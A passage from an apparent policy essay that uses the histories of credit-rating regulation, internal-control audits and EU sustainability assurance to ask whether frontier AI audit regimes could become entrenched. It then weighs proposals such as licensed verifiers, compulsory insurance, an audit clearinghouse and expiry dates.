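Moody's, by contrast, objected to the growing use of ratings in regulation, first in 1994 and again in a letter to the SEC (Moody's 1998). In a 2008 letter, it argued that if regulators treat all approved agencies as interchangeable, an agency can win business by giving higher ratings or asking for less information, and regulators gain a reason to interfere with how agencies reach their opinions. Moody's may well have believed this, but it also had less to lose by saying so than a newcomer would, because a well-known agency has less need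 of official approval.

Moody's Investors Service became less enthusiastic when the SEC proposed removing ratings from many of its rules in 2008. Moody's still supported the idea in principle but warned against wholesale removal while markets were fragile. That worry was reasonable, since Lehman Brothers went bankrupt ten days later.

Some of the firmest opposition to removing credit ratings from regulation came from their users. The Investment Company Institute's *ICI Urges SEC to Retain Credit Ratings in Money Market Fund Rule* (2008) argued that ratings set a floor below which money market funds could not invest. Pedrotty (2008), writing for the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also wanted to keep that floor. SIFMA, the securities industry association, cautioned against removal too, according to Investment Executive, although GlobalCapital's *SIFMA Backs SEC Rating Agency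 Move* reports that its task force later supported the change. These groups did not sell ratings, but they had built their own procedures around them, and a fund manager or a pension saver could lose from a bad replacement.

An official inquiry into the financial crisis blamed credit rating agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds. Congress responded to the crisis in July 2010 by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A ordered every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its regulations with its own standard of creditworthiness.

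#### Thirteen years to delete a reference

The tax authority removed its references to credit ratings within about a year, according to Orrick's *Section 939A*. The SEC changed its eligibility rules for simplified securities offerings in 2011, but Posner's *SEC adopts amendments to Form S-3 to Remove Reference to Credit Rating* explains that its staff tried to design the new test so that the same companies would pass. The rule on brokers' haircuts changed in 2014. In 2023, the SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* changed a set of rules against manipulating the price of new securities, thirteen years after Congress ordered the change and fifteen after the SEC first proposed it.

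There is little sign that the rating agencies caused the delay. The SEC received only eleven comment letters on its 2011 proposal, and the hard part was replacing the ratings. One commenter pointed out that without an objective standard, two brokers might apply haircuts of 9 percent and 15 percent to the same security. The SEC decided to let each broker judge whether a bond carried only a "minimal amount of credit risk", using written procedures that examiners could inspect. It added that ratings could still be a useful benchmark for checking that brokers had not become too lenient. The rule therefore no longer mentioned ratings, but a cautious broker had good reason to keep checking them.

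The three large credit rating agencies kept most of their market. According to the SEC (2025), they accounted for 98.8 percent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 percent at the end of 2023. Their share of revenue was 94.7 percent in 2012, according to Carrier Management, and 91.9 percent in 2023. They are less dominant outside government bonds. Without those bonds, their share of ratings in 2023 was about 79 percent. In the first half of 2024, a smaller rival, KBRA, rated nearly half of the private commercial mortgage bonds issued in America, by value.

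Investors still ask for the big rating agencies. Open Banker, an opinion newsletter that sides with the smaller agencies, reports that California's largest public pension fund accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes. Three decades of official approval may have created this habit. But the SEC chose the three in 1975 because they already led the market, so they might have dominated it without regulators' help.

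### Audits of internal controls

Company auditors were much more willing to fight reform. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the management of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine and report on that assessment. For example, if a company requires two managers to approve every payment above $10,000, management has to check whether this control works, and the auditor might then check fifty of those payments for both signatures.

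This gave auditors more work from existing clients. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 96 companies and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption from the outside check. Fees then generally levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all public companies, and the exact cost of the check is unknown because auditors don't bill for it separately. GAO estimated from an earlier survey that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies subject to the check spent on section 404.

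The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes as a model for AI, adopted the first auditing standard for this work in 2004 and replaced it in 2007, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. The 2007 version was still in force in 2025. GAO reports that the cost of the outside check fell for companies of all sizes between 2004 and 2013. Growing experience with the work probably explains some of the fall. Auditors had to learn a new standard that gave them less to do per client. Most of their skills must have carried over, because testing whether two managers signed for a payment is much the same job under either standard.

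#### The fight over small companies

Which companies had to buy the check mattered more to auditors. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares never had to start buying it, because the SEC kept postponing their deadline. Pillsbury's *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers* reports that in October 2009 the SEC announced a postponement to June 2010, which would be the last unless Congress intervened. Congress was by then considering a permanent exemption. The Center for Audit Quality, which is affiliated with the accountants' professional body, joined other groups in opposing the exemption in a letter to the leaders of the Senate banking committee, The Accountant reports. The Dodd-Frank Act nonetheless exempted nearly 6,000 companies, though together these made up only about 6 percent of American share capital.

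The auditors then tried to stop the exemption from spreading. They and a group representing institutional investors told the SEC that 81 percent of surveyed investors worried about a wider exemption (the Center for Audit Quality's *Investor concern over exemptions from section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*). The two groups also wrote to the House of Representatives in November 2011. In 2012, Congress still exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.

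In 2019 the SEC proposed an exemption from auditor attestation for companies with large share values but low revenues, such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug before they can sell it. Biotech companies and industry groups applauded the proposal, while investor and consumer advocates objected (Maine 2019, *Groups weigh in on proposal to exempt smaller companies from auditor attestation*). The SEC adopted the change in 2020. Weaver, in *SEC Poised to Expand Audit Attestation Exemption*, put the number of newly exempt companies at more than 500. If 500 companies each saved $219,000, auditors would have lost about $110 million a year.

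The auditors' side occasionally got its way. An SEC staff study recommended keeping the check for companies worth between $75 million and $250 million, and the Center for Audit Quality said it was pleased, as the Journal of Accountancy reported. A 2017 bill would have exempted companies worth up to $500 million. Auditors and two investor groups opposed it in a letter, and it never became law. But most bills fail, so this is weak evidence that the letter stopped it.

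The largest exemption may be yet to come. In May 2026 the SEC proposed new categories of public company that would newly exempt 26.7 percent of public companies from the outside check, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 81 percent of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would not need the check, and doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority to go that far. The auditors' response was milder than might be expected. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) supports simpler categories and lower costs, but asks for a more targeted reform and objects to exempting newly public companies for five years regardless of size.

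This comes closer to meeting the outcome test than anything in AI so far. Auditors campaigned for over a decade against what many of the companies they audit wanted, but Congress and the SEC repeatedly sided with the companies, and the auditors lost the fees. The auditors had respectable allies and a decent argument. GAO looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which a company had to correct its published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59 percent of the others. Exempt companies are also smaller and have fewer finance staff, which could explain part of the gap.

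### Sustainability reports

European audit firms had less time to get used to their new income from checking sustainability reports. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) required companies to have these reports checked, at first to a standard called limited assurance. If a manufacturer reports that its factories emitted 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an auditor giving limited assurance might compare this with last year's figure and ask managers about any surprising change, then state that nothing suggested the report was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level used in financial audits, the auditor might also visit factories and test the fuel records, and would state that the report was fair.

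Auditors could expect limited assurance to give way to reasonable assurance, which is more demanding and more lucrative. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* explains that the Commission was due to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026 and, if it found this feasible, for reasonable assurance by October 2028. The Omnibus proposal of February 2025 dropped the move to reasonable assurance and narrowed the directive to fewer companies. According to *Omnibus package*, a summary by Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, the proposal also limited the information that large companies could demand from suppliers with up to 1,000 employees. Many of those suppliers might otherwise have paid a consultant to help them answer.

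Suppose an audit firm had lined up 100 clients at €100,000 a year each for limited assurance and expected to charge them twice as much later for reasonable assurance, for a total of €20 million a year. If the reform left it with 20 clients and no move to reasonable assurance, it would earn €2 million a year. Most of the loss would be income it had never received, and the rest of its audit business would be unaffected.

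The EU published the final directive on 26 February 2026, a year after the proposal. It kept limited assurance compulsory for companies that still have to report. Companies with fewer than 1,000 employees get a voluntary reporting standard instead. Accountancy Europe (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the new deadline for the assurance standard. Mondaq's *The Omnibus Saga Comes to an End for Now* says the EU removed reasonable assurance to spare companies cost and complexity. Auditors could regain some clients if the EU widens the scope again, which a review clause allows, according to Grant Thornton's *EU Council signs off on agreement to simplify sustainability reporting* (2026).

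The accountancy body ACCA supported the aims of the reform and asked mainly for compatibility with international standards, and it got a result it could probably accept. The Commission had never proposed to abolish limited assurance, so this result doesn't show that accountants saved it.

### What the three trades lost and kept

| | Credit rating agencies | Auditors of internal controls | Auditors of sustainability reports |
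|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large: the big three employ 4,413 analysts | Large: thousands of corporate clients | Large in prospect, but most clients had not started reporting |
| Specificity | Low: investors want ratings anyway | Fairly low: the same staff audit the accounts | Moderate: some training useful only for the new reports |
| Voice | Moody's supported removal but urged caution; many users opposed it | Opposed wider exemptions, with investor groups | ACCA supported the reform's aims |
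| Outcome | Lost their place in federal rules, kept most of the market | Lost small clients, kept large ones | Lost expected clients and the stricter check, kept the basic one |

In both audit cases, politicians who wanted to cut costs exempted some companies from the audit and kept it for the rest. Germany's government is taking a similar approach to data protection officers. An exemption is easy to write and pleases thousands of small firms at once. It also lets auditors keep their largest clients, so they may oppose it less.

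Credit rating agencies don't fit this pattern, since they kept their customers after Congress removed their legal role. This suggests that users can also entrench a service, because they defend it once they have written it into their own rules and contracts. Its suppliers then have little need to lobby. Insurers or government buyers could likewise resist a redesign of AI safety frameworks, even if evaluators had no objection.

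### The reforms that nobody attempted

All three cases involve reforms that somebody proposed, so they make compliance trades look weaker than they are. A legislator who expects to lose to a powerful trade may not draft a bill. The trade then wins, and there is no vote, consultation or lobbying letter to study.

Suppose there are 100 badly designed rules, and weak compliance trades depend on 60 of them and strong trades on the other 40. Legislators try to reform 30 of the rules that weak trades depend on and succeed with 24. They try to reform only 4 of the rules that strong trades depend on and succeed with 1. Someone who studied the 34 attempts would count 25 successes, a rate of 74 percent, and might conclude that compliance trades rarely block anything, even though 39 of the 40 rules that strong trades depend on survived.

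The example also shows that unreformed rules aren't always entrenched. Legislators also left alone 30 of the rules with weak trades, perhaps because they were busy or nobody had noticed the problem. Other rules stay in place because they work.

The history of credit ratings provides some of this missing evidence. Moody's complained about the regulatory use of ratings in 1994, but Congress did not order regulators to remove them from their rules until 2010, after a financial crisis had badly damaged the agencies' reputation. A researcher who looked only at the years after 2008 would see the agencies losing their privileges when they were unusually weak, and miss the decades in which they kept them. Reformers can also leave the most contentious changes out of a proposal. The Commission may have left limited assurance alone because it thought the practice was useful or because it wanted to avoid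 a fight with the accountancy profession, and the published texts don't show which.

Early drafts of bills and interviews with former officials would be better evidence than final votes. In AI, it would help to know whether legislators in California or Illinois considered an alternative to company-written frameworks and dropped it, and who advised them to drop it.

### Why frontier AI may turn out differently

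The big rating agencies have about two million ratings outstanding, and thousands of companies buy audits of their controls, but perhaps fifteen developers are subject to frontier AI rules. SB 53 already largely exempts the smallest developers, so legislators who want to reduce the burden can't do it by exempting them, as Congress did for small public companies. They could raise the computing threshold, but the law is meant to cover the developers of the most capable models. They would have to change what the rules require or exempt a large developer entirely. Evaluators would therefore be less likely to lose clients gradually through exemptions and more likely to see the rules redesigned or repealed.

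AI also changes much faster than company accounts. An auditor who learned the 2007 standard could still use it eighteen years later, while an evaluator's tests may be out of date within a year or so, so evaluators have less old knowledge to protect. But the slow removal of credit ratings shows how long regulators can take even after Congress has decided. If a legislature dropped capability thresholds in 2030 and officials needed thirteen years to remove the last reference to them, they would finish in 2043.

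Frontier audits do not yet produce a grade as simple as AAA, which a pension fund can easily write into its rules. The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* could become such a grade. If governments bought AI only from developers with a certain level, and insurers and banks copied the requirement, developers could still have to buy audits after a legislature repealed the law requiring them.

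## Whether better audit rules can prevent entrenchment

How legislators write an audit law affects how hard it will be to replace. A good test is whether a later government could drop capability thresholds, or stop relying on company-written frameworks, without putting the firms that check compliance out of business. Four proposals would change who pays, picks or supervises auditors. Their supporters mostly want more honest and competent audits, so any effect on entrenchment is largely a by-product.

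| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who can revise the criteria | New interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Government sets outcomes; verifiers change their methods | Licensed verifiers |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, probably at each renewal | Insurers and firms that model AI risk |
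| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse, under government oversight | Its staff and the auditors it accredits |
| Overseer of auditors | Undecided | Undecided | The overseer, with government approval | The overseer and the auditors it accredits |

### Licensed verifiers that compete on methods

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out an early version of the first proposal, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments write technical rules too slowly for AI, but that if industry writes them, voters lose control over decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept. Under their scheme, government would set the outcomes and license private regulators, each of which would develop its own methods. Every developer, including Anthropic,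 would have to hire one of these regulators.

In their example, the government sets a date by which frontier developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group licenses a red-teaming company if its work "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to help make certain biological toxins. The group decides what counts as high confidence and revises that standard as testing improves.

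This would leave government fairly free to abandon the current template, because capability thresholds would be only one method among others. A verifier that found a cheaper way to achieve the same outcome could use it without waiting for a new law, and would probably win clients. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to keep methods current. They want verifiers to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since all would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences.

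Government oversight of verifiers only works if government can tell when a verifier falls short. For self-driving cars, it could compare accident rates, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a careful verifier leaves a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves 1 percent. After ten years, the careless verifier would still have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. Officials would have to judge the quality of the verifiers' tests instead, which takes the technical knowledge that government was short of in the first place.

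### Why developers might choose lenient verifiers

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier charges $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding a problem that would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million. A lenient verifier charges $3 million and has a 5 percent chance of finding it. The developer's expected cost is $22 million with the strict verifier and $8 million with the lenient one, so it has a good reason to hire the lenient one despite the higher fee.

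Hadfield and Clark would revoke bad verifiers' licences, license several competitors and make it easy for developers to switch. But there may be too few developers to support several verifiers. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. To keep every client below 15 percent, a verifier would need at least seven clients of equal size. If fifteen developers hired one verifier each, only two verifiers could meet that limit, which would leave little competition. Verifiers with plenty of other business could meet it more easily, which would favour large certifiers and accountancy firms over specialists.

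*Both eyes open* (2023), which models these markets formally, also raises the possibility of AI companies buying the start-ups that are supposed to regulate them.

Verifiers could also lobby to protect their own licences. They would have reason to oppose government testing and the licensing of new competitors, even if they had no attachment to capability thresholds. According to its *Congressional Briefing*, Fathom has already organised an AI assurance coalition, which met congressional staff in December 2025 to discuss a marketplace for assurance. Philanthropists fund Fathom, so verifiers can benefit from this work without paying for it, which eases the collective action problem Mancur Olson described.

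Regulatory markets would therefore make it easier to change how verifiers work but harder to get rid of them. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent because they kept their official status for decades.

### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance instead. As with AIUC's policies for AI agents, the insurer would risk its own money and could drop any test that didn't predict losses. It could also drop capability thresholds, since the law would only need to set how much cover a developer must buy.

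LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, whereas a company that insures the whole street has a reason to. LawAI's writer works for an AI insurer, which could gain from a mandate.

Reddy, in an essay on insurance and liability, explains that once an accident could cost more than a company owns, making it less severe may save the company nothing. The nuclear industry has used compulsory insurance for decades. The American Price-Anderson Act made reactor operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, from a pool of insurers. Every operator also has to contribute to the costs of a major accident at any reactor, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with compulsory private insurance,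 an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for catastrophes.

Insurers may not want the business, however. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop that Congress would prepare but not yet put into effect. Until better data is available, insurers would probably ask developers for whatever documents they already have, including their safety frameworks. Insurance could then entrench the template for several years before insurers had enough claims to test it.

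Insurance could also entrench contract wording and risk measures of its own. CSIS wants regulators to act before the industry's current wording for excluding AI risks "hardens into a second generation of forms". AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company and receive regular payments, but they could lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurred. They would need some measure of the risk to price the bonds. If contracts came to use that measure as widely as they use credit ratings, investors might defend it long after experts had lost confidence in it.

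### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors could no longer win work by being lenient. They would also have less to fear from a redesign, since the clearinghouse could assign them work under the new rules and perhaps use some of the fees to retrain their staff.

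A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone achieved. It also relied on pollution readings that a second team could repeat, and a judgment about catastrophic risk is harder to recheck.

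The American proposal's weak point is that developers can choose whether to join. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year and two left after harsh audits, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its budget, so its managers might hesitate to assign the strictest auditors. Compulsory fees would solve this, but they would also give the clearinghouse a secure income to defend. Its accreditation rules could also entrench the template if they required auditors to have experience with capability thresholds.

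### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, and government would have the final say on its standards. They recommend "durable goals but evolving practices", because rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let developers shop around for a favourable opinion. To prevent capture, many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove them.

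When the PCAOB replaced its first standard for internal-control audits, it changed how auditors worked without a new law. But Congress and the SEC decided which companies had to buy the audits, and a body overseeing AI auditors would have a similar limit. It could tell auditors to rely less on thresholds, but SB 53 would still require frameworks to cover them. It would also be unlikely to recommend government testing that would make its own job unnecessary.

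Whether better audit rules can prevent entrenchment depends largely on who controls the body that oversees audits. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the private organization that oversees American brokers. If developers controlled such a body, they could decide what auditors checked and when the criteria changed.

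### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators could instead give an ordinary audit law an expiry date. Opponents of a redesign can usually block it by winning one vote or securing one delay, but an expiring law lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it.

The Price-Anderson Act shows why this may not be enough. Congress passed it in 1957 with a ten-year limit on new coverage, and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. Nuclear operators had come to depend on it, so letting it lapse would have caused trouble. Legislators are likely to renew an AI law for the same reason if no replacement is ready.

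An expiry date would work better if it applied only to the template. Illinois, for example, could keep its annual audit permanently but have its requirements for the contents of safety frameworks expire after four years. Auditors who could learn to audit whatever replaced the frameworks would keep their income, so they would have less reason to defend the old ones.

According to the AI Frontiers essay, a Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations. These firms know from the start that the pilot may end, which should make them careful about investing in it. But they will probably be among the first to answer when legislators ask whether it worked.

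Reviews are less disruptive but easier to ignore, because the old rule continues unless someone changes it. They also tend to lead to revision rather than withdrawal. Despite ISO's regular reviews, the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lasted nine years, and its replacement kept the basic design. A committee of people who work with a standard is unlikely to conclude that nobody needs it. Legislators would learn more from a reviewer with no such stake, such as GAO, which doesn't sell internal-control audits and has compared their costs and benefits.

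### Outcomes in the statute, methods in regulation

A statute could require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe below a certain level and let an agency decide how they should show this. The agency could then replace capability thresholds without a vote in the legislature.

An audit rule can have little effect if its details are wrong. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Such a mistake takes longer to correct if the correction needs a new statute.

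But regulations can outlast their usefulness. The SEC struggled for years to find good substitutes for credit ratings, and an agency with a few overworked staff might likewise leave thresholds in place for lack of a good substitute, even if the statute let it change them. Moving methods into regulation also gives an unelected agency more discretion, and auditors may find it easier to influence a few officials than a legislature.

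### Public testing and independent experts

Officials who can test models themselves don't have to rely on auditors who say a redesign is impossible. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has also announced a voluntary programme for testing models on data they have not seen, but the first tasks involve image analysis and have little to do with safety frameworks.

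The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers rather than paying CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet. Private firms may well invent them faster. Government could still keep enough staff to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests and try alternatives, which would take far fewer people than testing every model. Public testers may also become attached to their own methods, but legislators would at least hear from two groups with different interests.

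Experts who don't depend on audit fees for their living could provide a further check. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and academics to take part in audits. A biologist with a university post would lose only a little extra income if a framework were redesigned. Such people could also sit on the committees that write the criteria, but the position of civil society groups on JTC 21 shows that membership alone is not enough. Independent experts would also need votes, pay for their time and preferably some of the chair positions.

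### What flexibility costs

Rules that are easy to change give evaluators less reason to learn how to check them. Suppose an evaluator could spend $1 million on training and equipment and earn $300,000 a year from it until the rules changed. If there is a 10 percent chance of a redesign each year, it can expect about ten years of income, or $3 million. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect only two years, or $600,000, and should not invest. It would break even at an annual chance of about 30 percent.

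Competent auditors are already scarce. Desai notes that the assurance profession took decades to establish its standards for competence and independence. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than qualified people can provide encourages corner-cutting. A law that might be gone in two years would make the shortage worse, so having competent auditors may require some lock-in.

Evaluators lose less from a redesign if their staff's skills are useful under other rules. Suppose the redesign comes after two years, but the same staff can then earn the evaluator $200,000 a year under the new rules. Over five years the evaluator makes $1.2 million, so the investment is still worthwhile. Governments could encourage this by accrediting people for general skills, such as testing a model's knowledge of biology, rather than for familiarity with one law's paperwork.

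They could also promise a few years' notice before a redesign, or pay for retraining. Paying auditors to adapt may be easier than spending years trying to overcome their opposition. Retraining 500 people at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, which is small compared with the harm that a bad safety rule could allow. Firms might invest carelessly if they expected the state to cover every loss, so paying only part of the cost would be sensible.
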